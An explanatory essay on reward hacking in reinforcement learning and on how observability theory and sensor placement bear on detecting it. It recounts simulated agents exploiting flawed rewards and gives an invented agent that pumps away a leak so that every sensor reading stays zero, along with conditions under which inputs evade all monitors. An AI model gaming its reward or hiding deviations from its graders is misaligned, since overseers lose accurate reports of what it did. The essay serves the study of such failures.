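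A cell approaching the floor at speed v can travel up to v·Δt before the next check, where Δt is the time step. If the corrective force acts like a spring of stiffness k, it can add up to

½k(vΔt)²

of energy that the creature never supplied. Doubling the time step could then quadruple the free energy. Cheney's team increased damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed the calculation of the time step. Cheney is also a co-author of Lehman and colleagues, whose account names the cause and the repairs but gives no measurements from before and after.

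Karl Sims ran into a related problem in the 1990s. His simulator calculated motion in small steps, with errors that accumulated during fast movement, and his swimming creatures gained unrealistic speed by twitching small body parts. After he patched this and another bug, evolution produced forms of locomotion that obeyed the simulated physics, with no remaining exploits visible on inspection.

Computers can also record extreme values incorrectly. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a score that favoured low mechanical stress. Some of the evolved programs applied a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so these programs received a perfect score for what would have been a terrible landing. Feldt became suspicious because near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once on a problem he expected to be hard.

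### Nine flawed rewards under controlled conditions

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* compares many agents trained on the same flawed reward. Pan and colleagues used simulations of traffic, COVID policy, insulin treatment and an Atari game, and varied the number of parameters in the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Besides misweighting and scope errors, their taxonomy includes *ontological* errors, in which the measured reward uses a different quantity to represent the same goal.

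| Simulation | Type of error | Flaw in the measured reward | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Velocity replaces commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Velocity counts only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
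| COVID | Misweighting | Too small a weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Atari | Misweighting | Too small a weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari | Ontological | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Ontological | Health risk replaces financial cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine rewards caused misalignment, and in four of those the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. Tests on small agents would have given little warning. Checking whether the measured and true rewards usually rise together would not have helped much either, because in most of these cases they were positively correlated even under the trained policies.

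The count of five also depends on how one strengthens the optimisation. When Pan and colleagues trained an Atari agent for longer on a reward that penalised jerky movement too little, true reward rose and then fell, although the table lists this misweighting as harmless.

The scope case most closely resembles a missing sensor. One of the researchers compared the trained policies' true rewards to label them acceptable or problematic. The team discarded the ambiguous ones, and 9 of the remaining 16 were problematic.

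Pan and colleagues then tested whether someone without access to the true reward could have identified those nine policies. They used three simple detectors, each of which measured how far a policy's choice of actions departed from that of a trusted policy produced by a small network. AUROC, the standard score for such detectors, is the probability that a detector ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one. Guessing gives 50%. Two detectors scored 74.6% and the third scored 57.1%. With 9 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, there are 63 possible pairs, so the first two detectors each ordered 47 pairs correctly and the third ordered 36.

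A second score in the study, F-1, reveals what the detectors would have been like to use. It equals

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of problematic policies that a detector flags, FP the number of acceptable ones it flags and FN the number of problematic ones it misses. The two better detectors had a best F-1 of 0.818. With these 16 policies, the only way to get that value is to flag all nine problematic policies along with four of the seven acceptable ones. The weakest detector's best was 0.720, which is what anyone would get by flagging all 16. These results also flatter the detectors, since the researchers chose each alarm threshold with the labels in hand.

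The study's picture of a car that stops on the on-ramp illustrates a different reward, which used average velocity instead of commute time. Small networks merged the car and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped it, which raised the average velocity but left its passengers stuck. As an invented example, suppose nine highway cars slow from 20 to 17 metres per second to let in one car travelling at 15. The average is then 16.8. If the tenth car stops and the others keep going at 20, the average is 18. The average already includes every car's speed, so extending the monitored area would not help. The reward has to count commute time, which the simulator can compute from the cars' positions.

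### Recent evidence from a simulated humanoid

Programmed rewards still fail in these ways. Bora trained one humanoid policy in stages and recorded what happened when parts of the reward were missing or weak. He removed the penalty for twisting the waist because it came from the configuration of a robot that turns with its hips. The waist then moved to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step.

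The policy with the twisted waist earned a higher total reward in training than the corrected policy (27.4 compared with 25.7), but the two totals come from different reward formulas. Fall rates are a fairer comparison, and they were 2.8% with the twisted waist and 5.3% with the corrected one. Twisting may have helped with balance, which would explain why training favoured it.

An omitted joint can end up at its limit even when twisting it helps very little. Suppose that each radian of twist q adds a to the reward. With no opposing term, the best value is the largest the joint allows. Subtracting a penalty μq² changes the problem to maximising

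aq − μq²

which has its peak at q = a/(2μ), or at the joint's limit if that comes first. A small penalty may therefore leave the joint against its stop. Bora eventually gave the policy a target angle for the waist and rewarded it for staying close. In the logged stages of the final lineage, the average error was less than 4 degrees.

The same robot crept forward when commanded to stand still, although its speed readings were adequate and the reward included them. The reward for obeying the command was exp(−v²/0.25), where v is the unwanted speed in metres per second, so the robot still received 0.85 out of 1 at 0.2 metres per second. Near zero, the lost reward grows with the square of v, so a benefit proportional to v, such as easier balance, outweighs it at low speeds. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

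Averaging the tracking error hid a larger failure in the leg-lift exercise. The training program made the exercise harder whenever the error, averaged over ten joints and the whole motion, fell below 0.25 radians. If one joint misses by e radians for 30% of the motion and the others are perfect, the average is 0.3e/10 = 0.03e. That joint would have to miss by more than 8 radians, over a full turn, to push the average above the threshold. In practice, the lifting hip missed by 59 degrees (about 1 radian), the average stayed at 0.06–0.07 radians, and the program raised the difficulty at every check. Bora recommends testing the largest error among the joints that should move and confirming that the foot has left the ground.

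Even his separate evaluation tested pushes at only about one point in the stride, because he reset all the simulated robots together and pushed them after a fixed delay. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of them, compared with 50% for a push four times as strong. When he randomised the timing over one second, stronger pushes caused more falls, as expected. Adding more robots to the original test would have reduced random error but not the bias from the fixed timing.

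This is one author's work on one simulated robot, and nobody else has repeated it. But it includes the formulas, the measurements and the effects of several repairs, which few of the older cases do.

### How much the anecdotes can establish

These collections can't be used to estimate how often hand-coded rewards fail. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 stories, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. Nobody counted the rewards that worked, and people have little reason to submit stories about them.

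Anecdotes also undercount exploits because people can report only the ones they notice, and a creature that somersaults on screen is easier to notice than a policy that makes side streets slightly slower. Lehman and colleagues observe that researchers tend to treat such surprises as obstacles, fix the bug and move on without publishing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes reward hacking as "a practical daily issue" and advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. This suggests that many cases go unrecorded, but it doesn't show how often reward hacking occurs. The five out of nine in the controlled study doesn't show that either, because Pan and colleagues built all nine rewards to be flawed.

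The collections share contributors as well as cases. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Victoria Krakovna, who led or helped to lead the earlier collecting, all co-wrote the 2026 sequel. They have been careful to get accounts from the researchers involved, so the events probably happened, but the selection may still be unrepresentative.

An odd behaviour can also look like an exploit without being one. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) describes a small teaching environment with a pit that the agent ought to avoid. When falling in earned 20 points, the best policy by measured reward was to head for the nearest pit, and the agent learned to do so in all ten runs. When falling in earned 5 points, below the break-even value of about 7.8, avoiding the pit was the better policy, but an undertrained agent still went there, which the researchers at first took for reward hacking. The agent in the 20-point case needs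 a different reward, but the undertrained one, which behaves identically, needs more training.

Identifying an exploit requires comparing the measured reward for the odd behaviour with what the intended behaviour would earn. Krcah's pole-vaulters scored nearly ten times as much as those that jumped as intended, so they clearly exploited the score. The one-sentence entries on the moved table and the reversing robot don't include the numbers for this comparison.

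## What observability theory can and cannot guarantee

Vamplew's line-following robot got the same sensor reading whichever way it moved along the track. A series of readings can sometimes distinguish such states, because different states tend to change differently over time. *Observability theory*, a branch of control engineering that grew out of Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960, provides tests for when this is possible. Under the right conditions, these tests can prove that a set of sensors leaves no blind spot. But the proofs require a model of the system, and the basic ones also assume that the observer knows every input to it, including the agent's actions.

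### Recovering a state from a series of readings

The theory is simplest for a *linear system*, in which the next value of each variable is a weighted sum of the current values. The state is a list x of n numbers, and

x(t+1) = Ax(t)
y(t) = Cx(t)

The matrix A contains the weights, C is the sensor map, and y is the list of readings. The system is *observable* if the readings over time determine the starting state, and therefore every later state.

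Each reading supplies equations for the unknown starting state: y(0) = Cx(0), then y(1) = CAx(0), then y(2) = CA²x(0), and so on. Stacking the first n of these matrices gives the *observability matrix*

O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

where semicolons separate the rows. The equations have a single solution if and only if O has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are independent of one another. Waiting longer can't raise the rank, because every higher power of A is a weighted sum of the powers already in the stack.

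As an example, take a cart that rolls along a rail at constant velocity. Its state is its position p and velocity v, and in each time step p grows by v, so

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

If the sensor reads only velocity, then C and CA are both [0, 1], so the rank is 1 and the position stays hidden. Two carts a metre apart with the same velocity will always produce the same readings. If the sensor reads only position, then C = [1, 0] and CA = [1, 1]. These rows are independent, so the rank is 2. The grader can read the position directly and calculate the velocity as y(1) − y(0).

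A reward for stopping at a certain point on the rail would therefore have a permanent blind spot if it were computed from velocity readings alone. The rank test assumes that the cart's starting position is unknown. If the grader also had that position, it could remove the blind spot by adding up the velocities, although errors would accumulate in the sum.

The *observability index* is the smallest number of readings that determines the starting state. *Efficient Constrained Sensor Placement for Observability of Linear Systems via Greedy Algorithms* (Dey, Balachandran and Chatterjee, 2017) uses it to measure how quickly an observer can recover the state. The index is 2 for the position sensor, so two readings are enough to calculate velocity, but a reward that uses only the latest reading can't score it. Fixing this readout failure requires adding memory to the grader rather than another sensor.

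### How clearly the readings separate states

The rank test gives a yes or a no, but a system can pass it and still be useless in practice. Suppose the cart's sensor reads velocity plus a hundredth of the position, so C = [0.01, 1]. The rank is 2, and the grader can solve for both variables:

v = 100 × [y(1) − y(0)]
p = 100 × [y(0) − v]

An error of only 0.001 in the second reading then makes the velocity wrong by 0.1 and the position wrong by 10.

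Engineers measure the degree of observability with the *observability Gramian*. For N readings it is

W = CᵀC + (CA)ᵀ(CA) + … + (CAᴺ⁻¹)ᵀ(CAᴺ⁻¹)

where ᵀ marks the transpose. For a starting state x, the number xᵀWx is the sum of the squared readings that follow. Smocot, Forbes and Sedal (2026), in *Observability-Informed Optimal Sensor Placement for Soft Robots*, describe it as the energy that passes from the state to the sensors.

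The smallest eigenvalue of W is the least energy that any starting state of length 1 can produce in the readings, and its eigenvector is the direction that affects the readings least. If this eigenvalue is zero, some different starting states produce identical readings. If it is positive and each reading has an independent random error of standard deviation σ, the least-squares estimate of the starting state along that eigenvector has a standard deviation of σ divided by the square root of the eigenvalue.

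| Sensor on the cart | Readings | Smallest eigenvalue | Error in weakest direction | Sum of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 2 | 0 | Unlimited | 2 |
| Velocity + 0.01 × position | 2 | 0.000000005 | 14,000σ | 2.02 |
| Position | 2 | 0.38 | 1.6σ | 3 |
| Position | 10 | 2.8 | 0.6σ | 295 |

With two position readings, the weakest direction corresponds to a cart that starts at 0.53 and rolls back through zero at a speed of 0.85. Both readings, 0.53 and −0.32, are fairly small. Eight more readings reduce the error because a moving cart eventually gets far from zero, where its position readings are large.

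The last column of the table is the *trace* of W, another common measure. As Smocot and colleagues note, a large trace doesn't guarantee that every eigenvalue is above zero. A thousand velocity readings raise the trace to 1,000 but add no information about position, so average visibility can keep improving while a blind spot remains.

These eigenvalues depend on the units. Measuring the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres changes them, even though the cart is the same, so designers first have to scale each variable by how much an error in it matters. *Computational Analysis of Control Systems Using Dynamic Optimization* (2009) shows that some systems that pass the rank test are practically unobservable, while some that fail it leave only a small ambiguity. Engineers also use the Gramian to choose where to put sensors.

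### Recovering only what the reward scores

A grader rarely needs the whole state. If the reward depends only on some weighted sums of the variables, Fx, the readings have to determine only those. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2024), in *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability*, call a system *functionally observable* if the inputs and readings over some finite time determine Fx at the start. The test is

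rank [O; F] = rank O

Adding F to the stack must not raise the rank, which means F must be a weighted sum of the rows of O. For the cart with the velocity sensor, a reward for speed uses F = [0, 1] and passes. A reward for position uses F = [1, 0] and fails because it raises the rank from 1 to 2.

*On Functional Observability of Nonlinear Systems and the Design of Functional Observers* (2025) extends the definition to any function of the state, requiring that the same series of readings never correspond to two different values of the function. If the function is the true reward, this condition rules out every blind spot, provided that the grader uses the whole series. Aliased states can remain, but their true rewards are equal.

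Estimating one variable can require much less than full observability. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with ten variables and sensors on two of them. One variable has no path of influence to either sensor, so the observability matrix has rank 9 instead of 10 and the system fails the ordinary test. The variable of interest influences the sensors, and an estimator can recover it by tracking two quantities. The rank condition proves only that some estimator exists, and building one requires further conditions.

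Under both definitions, the value at a given moment may become known only after later readings, so a grader may have to assign the reward for a step several steps late or at the end of the run.

### When nobody logs the agent's actions

The definition of functional observability includes the inputs among the things the observer knows. With inputs u, the system becomes

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

If the grader has a record of the inputs u, it can calculate their contribution to the readings and subtract it, so the rank test doesn't change. A grader that has only the sensor readings can't do this.

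Suppose, as an invented example, that a leak in a machine room doubles every hour. The water runs into a tray, a sensor measures the contents at the end of the hour, and the tray then empties. An agent can pump water out before the measurement. Let x₁ be the water in the tray, x₂ the hourly leak, and u the agent's contribution, which is negative when it pumps water out:

x₁(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t)
x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t)
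y(t) = x₁(t)

Here C = [1, 0] and CA = [0, 1], so the rank is 2 and the system is observable. A grader that logs u can calculate the leak as

x₂(t) = y(t+1) − u(t)

Without the log, the agent can choose u = −x₂ and pump out exactly what leaks in. If the tray starts empty and the leak starts at 1 litre an hour, the leak reaches 512 litres in the tenth hour, but every reading is zero. A dry room with an idle pump produces the same readings. If the measured reward is minus the reading, this policy gets the highest possible measured reward while the true reward is no better than with an idle pump, so the policy is an exploit. If the agent could also repair the leak, but doing so lowered the measured reward, training would favour pumping.

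The agent can infer the leak from the tray sensor and its record of its own actions, without a sensor on the leak itself. Suppose it stays idle for the first hour and the tray sensor reads 1. It can then work out that the leak was 1 litre and is now 2, and cancel it from then on. For a grader with the same readings but no action log, a 1 followed by zeros could equally be a single spill.

Substituting u = −x₂ into the equations changes A to [[0, 0], [0, 2]], and the rank drops to 1. Zhang and Johansson (2019), in *Synthesis for Controllability and Observability of Logical Control Networks*, note that state feedback can change a linear system's observability, although it can't change whether the inputs can steer the system. A rank test on the machine room before training therefore doesn't establish that a grader without the action log can detect the leak after training, because the trained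 policy is then part of the system.

Basar, Meyn and Perkins (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design*, warn that in optimal control the cost can be zero while a state that doesn't affect it grows without limit. *Adversarial Observability and Performance Trade-offs in Optimal Control* (2025) designs controllers that deliberately reduce observability, making the state harder for an outsider to reconstruct, while limiting the loss of performance.

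### Strong observability and undetectable inputs

A system is *strongly observable* if the readings determine the state whatever the unlogged inputs are. For a linear system, this means the readings can stay at zero only if the state does too. The leak system is not strongly observable because its readings stay at zero while x₂ grows.

The algebraic sign of such a failure is an *invariant zero*. This is a number s for which some nonzero state x and some input g satisfy

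Ax + Bg = sx
Cx = 0

Starting from x, the inputs g, sg, s²g and so on then take the state through sx, s²x, s³x and so on without producing a reading. In the leak system, s = 2, x = (0, 1) and g = −1, which is the pumping policy. *Cyber-Physical Security of Vehicles* (2024) cites the general theorem that a linear system is strongly observable if and only if it has no invariant zeros. If it has zeros but all of them are stable, the system is *strongly detectable*, meaning anything the inputs hide dies away. In a system that moves in steps, a zero is stable if its magnitude is below 1. If the leak halved every hour, s would be 0.5, and the agent could still hide the water, but the leak would die away by itself.

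Where the agent acts can matter as much as the sensor. Suppose the agent controls a valve on the leaking pipe instead of a pump in the tray. The equations become x₁(t+1) = x₂(t) and x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t) + u(t). Each reading now equals the previous hour's leak, so the agent can keep the readings at zero only by stopping the leak. This version has no invariant zeros, and the grader doesn't need to log the valve.

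Security researchers study the same equations with an attacker in place of the agent. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) proves that an attacker can evade every monitor if and only if the system has an invariant zero for the inputs the attacker controls. In one demonstration, an undetectable attack steals water from a reservoir in a simulated supply network.

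They compared three kinds of monitor. The first checks each set of readings separately and misses every attack on the state, because any reading Cx is consistent with some state. Many reward programs have this weakness, since they score one frame at a time. The second has a model of the system, so it can compare readings across time and misses fewer attacks. The third can also inject test signals, but this doesn't help in the worst case, because the responses to different inputs add up in a linear system. If the grader pours 3 litres into the tray as a test, the sensor reads 3 both when there is no leak and when the agent has pumped the leaked liquid away. Test signals do catch cruder attacks, such as replaying old sensor recordings.

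Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an attacker who has the exact equations, the full state and unlimited computing power, so an undetectable input may exist without training ever finding it. In the leak example, though, a reward for low readings directly encourages the policy to use one, and the policy required is simple. A system without invariant zeros offers a stronger assurance, because no policy can hide a deviation completely, however capable the agent is. If the sensors are noisy, the agent may still be able to hide small deviations.

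### Which actions need a log

Full strong observability is again more than a grader needs. Darouach (2026), in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, gives a rank test for whether the readings determine a chosen function of the state despite unknown inputs. It puts the unknown inputs in the list of unknowns alongside the starting state. For the leak, the unknowns are x₁, x₂, u(0) and u(1), and the first two readings are

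y(0) = x₁
y(1) = x₂ + u(0)

Written as rows of numbers, these are [1, 0, 0, 0] and [0, 1, 1, 0], which have rank 2. A reward that scores the leak adds the row [0, 1, 0, 0] and raises the rank to 3, so the readings don't determine that reward. A reward that scores the water in the tray adds [1, 0, 0, 0], which leaves the rank at 2, so the readings are enough to compute it. Logging u(0) adds the row [0, 0, 1, 0] to the readings, which then determine the leak too. Designers can repeat this calculation for each action and each quantity in the reward to find which records they need.

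Darouach's main example is an electric motor that turns a load through a flexible shaft. Sensors read the speeds of the motor and the load and the twist in the shaft, but nobody measures an outside torque on the load. The motor obeys

J × (rate of change of motor speed) = K × current − b × motor speed − k × twist

where J, K, b and k are known constants. The outside torque doesn't appear in this equation, so a grader could solve it for the current. In Darouach's simulation, the error of an estimate of the current shrank to zero although the torque kept varying. The load's absolute angle is different. The sensors give its rate of change but not its starting value, and even a complete log of the torque wouldn't supply that. The same three sensors would therefore support a reward for low current but not one for pointing the load in a given direction.

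A log helps only if it records the input that reaches the system. Suppose an operator sends the pump a command v, and a controller on the pump applies u = v − x₂. The next reading is y = v. A grader that logged only v would find that the reading matched the command exactly, and would miss the leak. A flow meter on the pump's outlet would reveal it. The meter needn't be very accurate, because if it registers only 95% of the flow, the grader still detects 95% of the leak.

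This also clarifies what Amodei and colleagues meant when they wrote that some reward based only on actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective. If the grader in the machine room has only the observations and not the actions, it must give the same reward to a room pumped dry after a leak as to a room that stayed dry.

### Finite states and histories that separate them

Many tasks have a finite set of states instead of continuous variables. Zhang and Johansson's test for these tasks involves listing every pair of different states with the same reading, then drawing an arrow wherever one action takes both states in a pair to states that again share a reading. If the agent can follow these arrows forever, or if some action takes both states in a pair to the same state, the readings may never distinguish the pair.

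One of their examples has a visible bit x₁, a hidden bit x₂ and an action u, each equal to 0 or 1:

next x₁ = x₂ AND u
next x₂ = (NOT x₁) OR u
y = x₁

The states (0, 0) and (0, 1) both give the reading 0. Action 1 takes them to (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the next reading distinguishes them. Action 0 takes both to (0, 1), and no later reading can reveal which state the system started in. Similarly, a robot that drops a cup could leave the pieces on the floor, where a later camera view would show them, or throw them away.

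For this reason, Zhang and Johansson count a system as observable only if every sequence of actions separates every pair of states. This standard is appropriate when the agent chooses the actions. A log of the actions doesn't solve the problem here, because the grader can know that the agent chose action 0 without knowing what that action erased. In a linear system, by contrast, known inputs don't affect observability.

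In a *partially observable Markov decision process*, an action determines only the probability of each possible next state, and a state determines only the probability of each possible reading. The history may then make one state more likely without showing for certain which state is the true one. A grader can calculate the probability of each state given the history, called the *belief*, and give the average true reward under it.

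This works only if the grader's assumptions about the agent remain correct. Suppose that a robot's wheel slips in 30% of runs in which it scrapes the furniture and in 10% of the others, and that it scrapes in 20% of runs before training. After a slip, the probability of a scrape is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 43%

If training raises the share of runs with scraping to 80%, the same slip implies a scraping probability of about 92%. A grader that still uses 43% penalizes the robot for less than half of the scraping. Correcting the figure requires a held-out measurement of how often the robot now scrapes, or a log of actions that predict scraping.

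### Contact, unknown models and missing variables

Most robots are nonlinear, and contact with objects makes the mathematics much harder. For example, a fingertip sensor might report force in proportion to how far the finger presses into an object, and zero otherwise. While the finger is in the air, small changes in the object's position don't change the reading, so the position fails an observability test at that state, though it passes once the finger touches the object. The agent therefore influences what the grader can measure by choosing whether to touch the object.

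Standard nonlinear tests replace A and C with the slopes of the equations near a particular state. In *State-Robust Observability Measures for Sensor Selection in Nonlinear Dynamic Systems*, Kazma, Nugroho and colleagues (2023) assume smooth equations, which rules out sudden impacts. They note that the result depends on the starting state, which designers seldom know, so they average their measure over several starting states near the true one. The average may still hide a state in which the sensors work badly, and a trained agent may spend most of its time in that state.

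A nonzero slope also doesn't rule out a distant state with the same reading. For example, a sensor that reports the sine of a fixed joint angle reads 0.5 at both 30 and 150 degrees. Both angles pass the local test because the slope is nonzero at each, but no number of readings can distinguish them.

Designers who have a simulator can test observability numerically instead of algebraically. *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems* (2020) describes a method that runs the system with each state variable moved slightly up, then slightly down, and compares the readings. The result applies only to the starting state and inputs tested, and training may produce different ones. *Avoiding observability singularities in output feedback bilinear systems* (2019) explains that some inputs can make a nonlinear system unobservable over any length of time, and that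 a feedback controller may produce them. An input can also make a system observable. In an example from *Nonlinear Unknown Input Observability* (2015), the state is observable only when an unknown input is nonzero.

All these tests need a model of the system. *Informativity of noisy data for structural properties of linear systems* (2020) investigates when noisy measurements can establish observability or strong observability without an exact model, but only for linear systems. Another approach uses only the pattern of which variables influence which. Montanari and colleagues prove that if a network's pattern passes their test, a system with that pattern is functionally observable with probability 1, because only exceptional values of the weights on those influences can make it fail to be.

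Training can produce those exceptional values. If the agent in the machine room pumps out a share k of the leak, the next reading is (1 − k)x₂. For a random k, some trace of the leak almost certainly remains, and a grader given k could scale the reading up. But a reward for low readings pushes k towards 1, the only value that removes the trace. A guarantee for almost all systems therefore offers little protection when an optimiser sets some of the weights.

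Finally, a model may omit a variable. The cart with the position sensor has rank 2 out of 2 and passes every linear test above. Suppose it carries glassware, and let a third variable record how much has broken. If the breakage doesn't affect the cart's motion, the third column of O contains only zeros and the rank is 2 out of 3. The position readings will still match the two-variable model's predictions however much glass has broken, so they can't reveal the omission. If broken glass jammed a wheel, the readings would depart from those predictions, and the designers would have a reason to look.

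## Where to place sensors when the agent adapts

Observability tests evaluate an already chosen set of sensors. To choose that set on a limited budget, designers pick k of n candidate sensors to maximise a score f(S) for the chosen set S. They can rarely try every set. Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, consider 2,701 possible sites for control equipment on a model of the European power grid, and there are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten of them. Their proofs concern actuators, the devices that drive a system, but the results also apply to sensors.

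### Scoring a set of sensors

The common scores come from the observability Gramian, which measures how strongly each direction of the state affects the readings. The Gramian of a set of sensors is the sum of their individual Gramians. Suppose a robot carries a tray, and only the robot's position and the tray's tilt matter. One camera would add 4 to the Gramian's entry for position, another camera would add 3 to the same entry, and a tilt sensor would add 1 to the entry for tilt. The budget allows two of these sensors.

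| Pair | Trace | Determinant | Smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cameras | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Better camera and tilt sensor | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Worse camera and tilt sensor | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The trace is *modular*, meaning that each sensor adds the same amount whichever others are present. A designer can therefore maximise the trace by scoring the sensors one at a time and taking the top k. Here that means choosing both cameras and leaving the tilt unmeasured.

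The logarithm of the determinant is *submodular*, which means that it has diminishing returns. If S is part of a larger set T, and sensor j is in neither, then

f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {j}) − f(T)

The rank of the Gramian, which counts the independent directions that affect the readings, is submodular too. For such scores, designers can use the *greedy algorithm*, which repeatedly adds whichever sensor raises the score most. Its guarantee has a short proof. Let d be the gap between the current score and the best possible score with k sensors. Adding all k sensors of the best set would close the gap, so by diminishing returns at least one of them closes d/k or more by itself. The greedy choice does at least as well, and after k steps the remaining gap is at most

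(1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of the original one. This is 25% for two sensors and approaches 1/e, about 37%, as k grows. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 63% of the best possible improvement, and no fast algorithm can promise more unless P = NP. The proof also requires that adding a sensor never lowers the score.

The log determinant is minus infinity until the sensors make the whole state observable. Designers can start with a set of sensors that already does this, or use the rank to choose the first few sensors. Dey and colleagues prove the same 63% guarantee for the number of variables that a set of sensors makes observable, given only which variables influence which.

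In practice, greedy selection often does much better than its guarantee. Summers and colleagues used it to choose 7 of 25 sites on a randomly generated system, then compared the result with all 480,700 possible sets. The greedy set reached about 99% of the best log determinant and beat 99.93% of the other sets. The guarantee of 63% of the best score was uninformative in this case, because every possible set exceeded it.

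### Where the greedy guarantee fails

The smallest eigenvalue is the most natural score for finding blind spots because it corresponds to the direction that affects the readings least, but it is not submodular. In the example above, the tilt sensor adds 0 to an empty set and 1 to a set that contains a camera, so its gain grows as the set grows. When a greedy search starts from an empty set, no first sensor raises the score. Summers and colleagues found that, on 10,000 random systems, greedily maximising the smallest eigenvalue produced a slightly lower smallest eigenvalue on average than greedily minimising the trace of the inverse Gramian.

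That last score matters because it is proportional to the total squared error when each reading has independent noise of equal size. Summers and colleagues also offered a proof that the score has diminishing returns, but *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy* (2016) gives a counterexample. The proof squares both sides of an inequality, which is valid for positive numbers but not for matrices in general. *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics* (2017) develops guarantees for scores that lack diminishing returns.

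A similar split appears with the *Kalman filter*, the standard method for estimating the state of a linear system from noisy readings. *Sensor Placement for Optimal Kalman Filtering* (Tzoumas, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2015) proves that greedy selection keeps its 63% guarantee for the log determinant of the filter's error over a finite period. For the long-run mean squared error, *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection for Kalman Filtering* (Ye, Roy and Sundaram, 2017) proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any constant factor of the best choice, unless P = NP. *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection and Attack* (2020) shows that greedy selection can be arbitrarily bad on this measure, even with only three state variables.

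Tzoumas and colleagues also find that adding sensors is an inefficient way to reduce the error. The number of sensors must grow in proportion to the number of variables to keep the mean squared error fixed as a system grows, whereas the number of readings per sensor needs to grow only logarithmically.

### A test on a soft robot arm

The usual alternative to greedy search is to relax the problem, according to *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026). The designer gives each sensor a weight between 0 and 1, instead of including or excluding it, and maximises the score over the weights. If the best weights are all 0 or 1, they also solve the original problem.

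Smocot and colleagues tried this on a 12 cm segment of an air-driven silicone arm. Motion-capture cameras tracked seven points along it, and a Kalman filter estimated the arm's shape from one, two or three of them. The researchers compared the chosen points with evenly spaced ones, taking the filter's estimate from all seven points as the true shape. The table gives the median error in millimetres over 30 trials with smoothly varying pressure.

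| Position sensors | Evenly spaced | Best by trace | Best by log determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.01 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The large gain with one sensor comes from putting it at the tip, which moves most, whereas the baseline sensor was deliberately placed in the middle. With more sensors, the method had little advantage. Maximising the trace crowded them near the tip, where their readings were redundant, like those of the two cameras in the tray example. When the pressure changed in a sudden step, three evenly spaced sensors did better than both optimised sets. Optimising the smallest eigenvalue gave fractional weights in every case with position sensors, so it did not produce a placement.

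The optimised sets did better for strain sensors, which measure local bending. But in the same study, adding three evenly spaced strain sensors to a single position sensor in the middle of the arm raised the filter's median error from 3.01 mm to 6.78 mm. Extra readings can't raise the expected error of a filter that has a correct model and weights them correctly. The researchers had derived the strain readings from the tracked positions, and those readings were presumably less accurate than the filter assumed.

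Good sensor placement also depends on the motion being measured. Andrews and Morgansen (2025), in *Optimal Fiducial Marker Placement for Satellite Proximity Operations Using Observability Gramians*, chose where to put visual markers on a satellite so that another could track it during a simulated flyby. The best markers were far apart and in places where small changes in motion altered the readings most, although other markers would have been visible for longer. A different flyby could favour different markers. When an agent is still to be trained, the designer has to choose the sensors before knowing what motion training will produce.

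### Sensors that serve the agent

One branch of the literature does let behaviour depend on the sensors, but those sensors inform the agent's decisions. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja, 2024) defines the *optimal observability problem*. Given a decision process, a budget of B distinct observations and a threshold τ, the problem is to determine whether some assignment of observations to states lets the agent reach its goal at an expected cost of at most τ.

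Their main example is a three-by-three grid:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | s1 | s2 |
| s3 | s4 | s5 |
| s6 | s7 | s8 (goal) |

The agent starts on a random square other than the goal. If it always knows where it is, it needs 2.25 steps on average. Sensors on s2 and s5 are enough to match this, because the agent can go right when it gets no signal and down when it gets one. For sensors on s1 and s2, Konsta and colleagues give 2.75 steps. That seems slightly too high, since an agent with a memory can average 2.5 by going right, down and right again until a sensor reveals its position, but this pair is still worse than s2 and s5.

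Another of their examples shows that the number of observations can matter less than how they group the states. The agent starts on one of four squares in a line, two on each side of the goal, and each move succeeds half the time. If its two possible observations are "near" and "far", an agent without memory can do no better than move at random, and needs 10 steps on average. If they are "left" and "right", it needs 3, the same as with full information. (Konsta and colleagues give 4, but that is the average from the two outer squares alone.)

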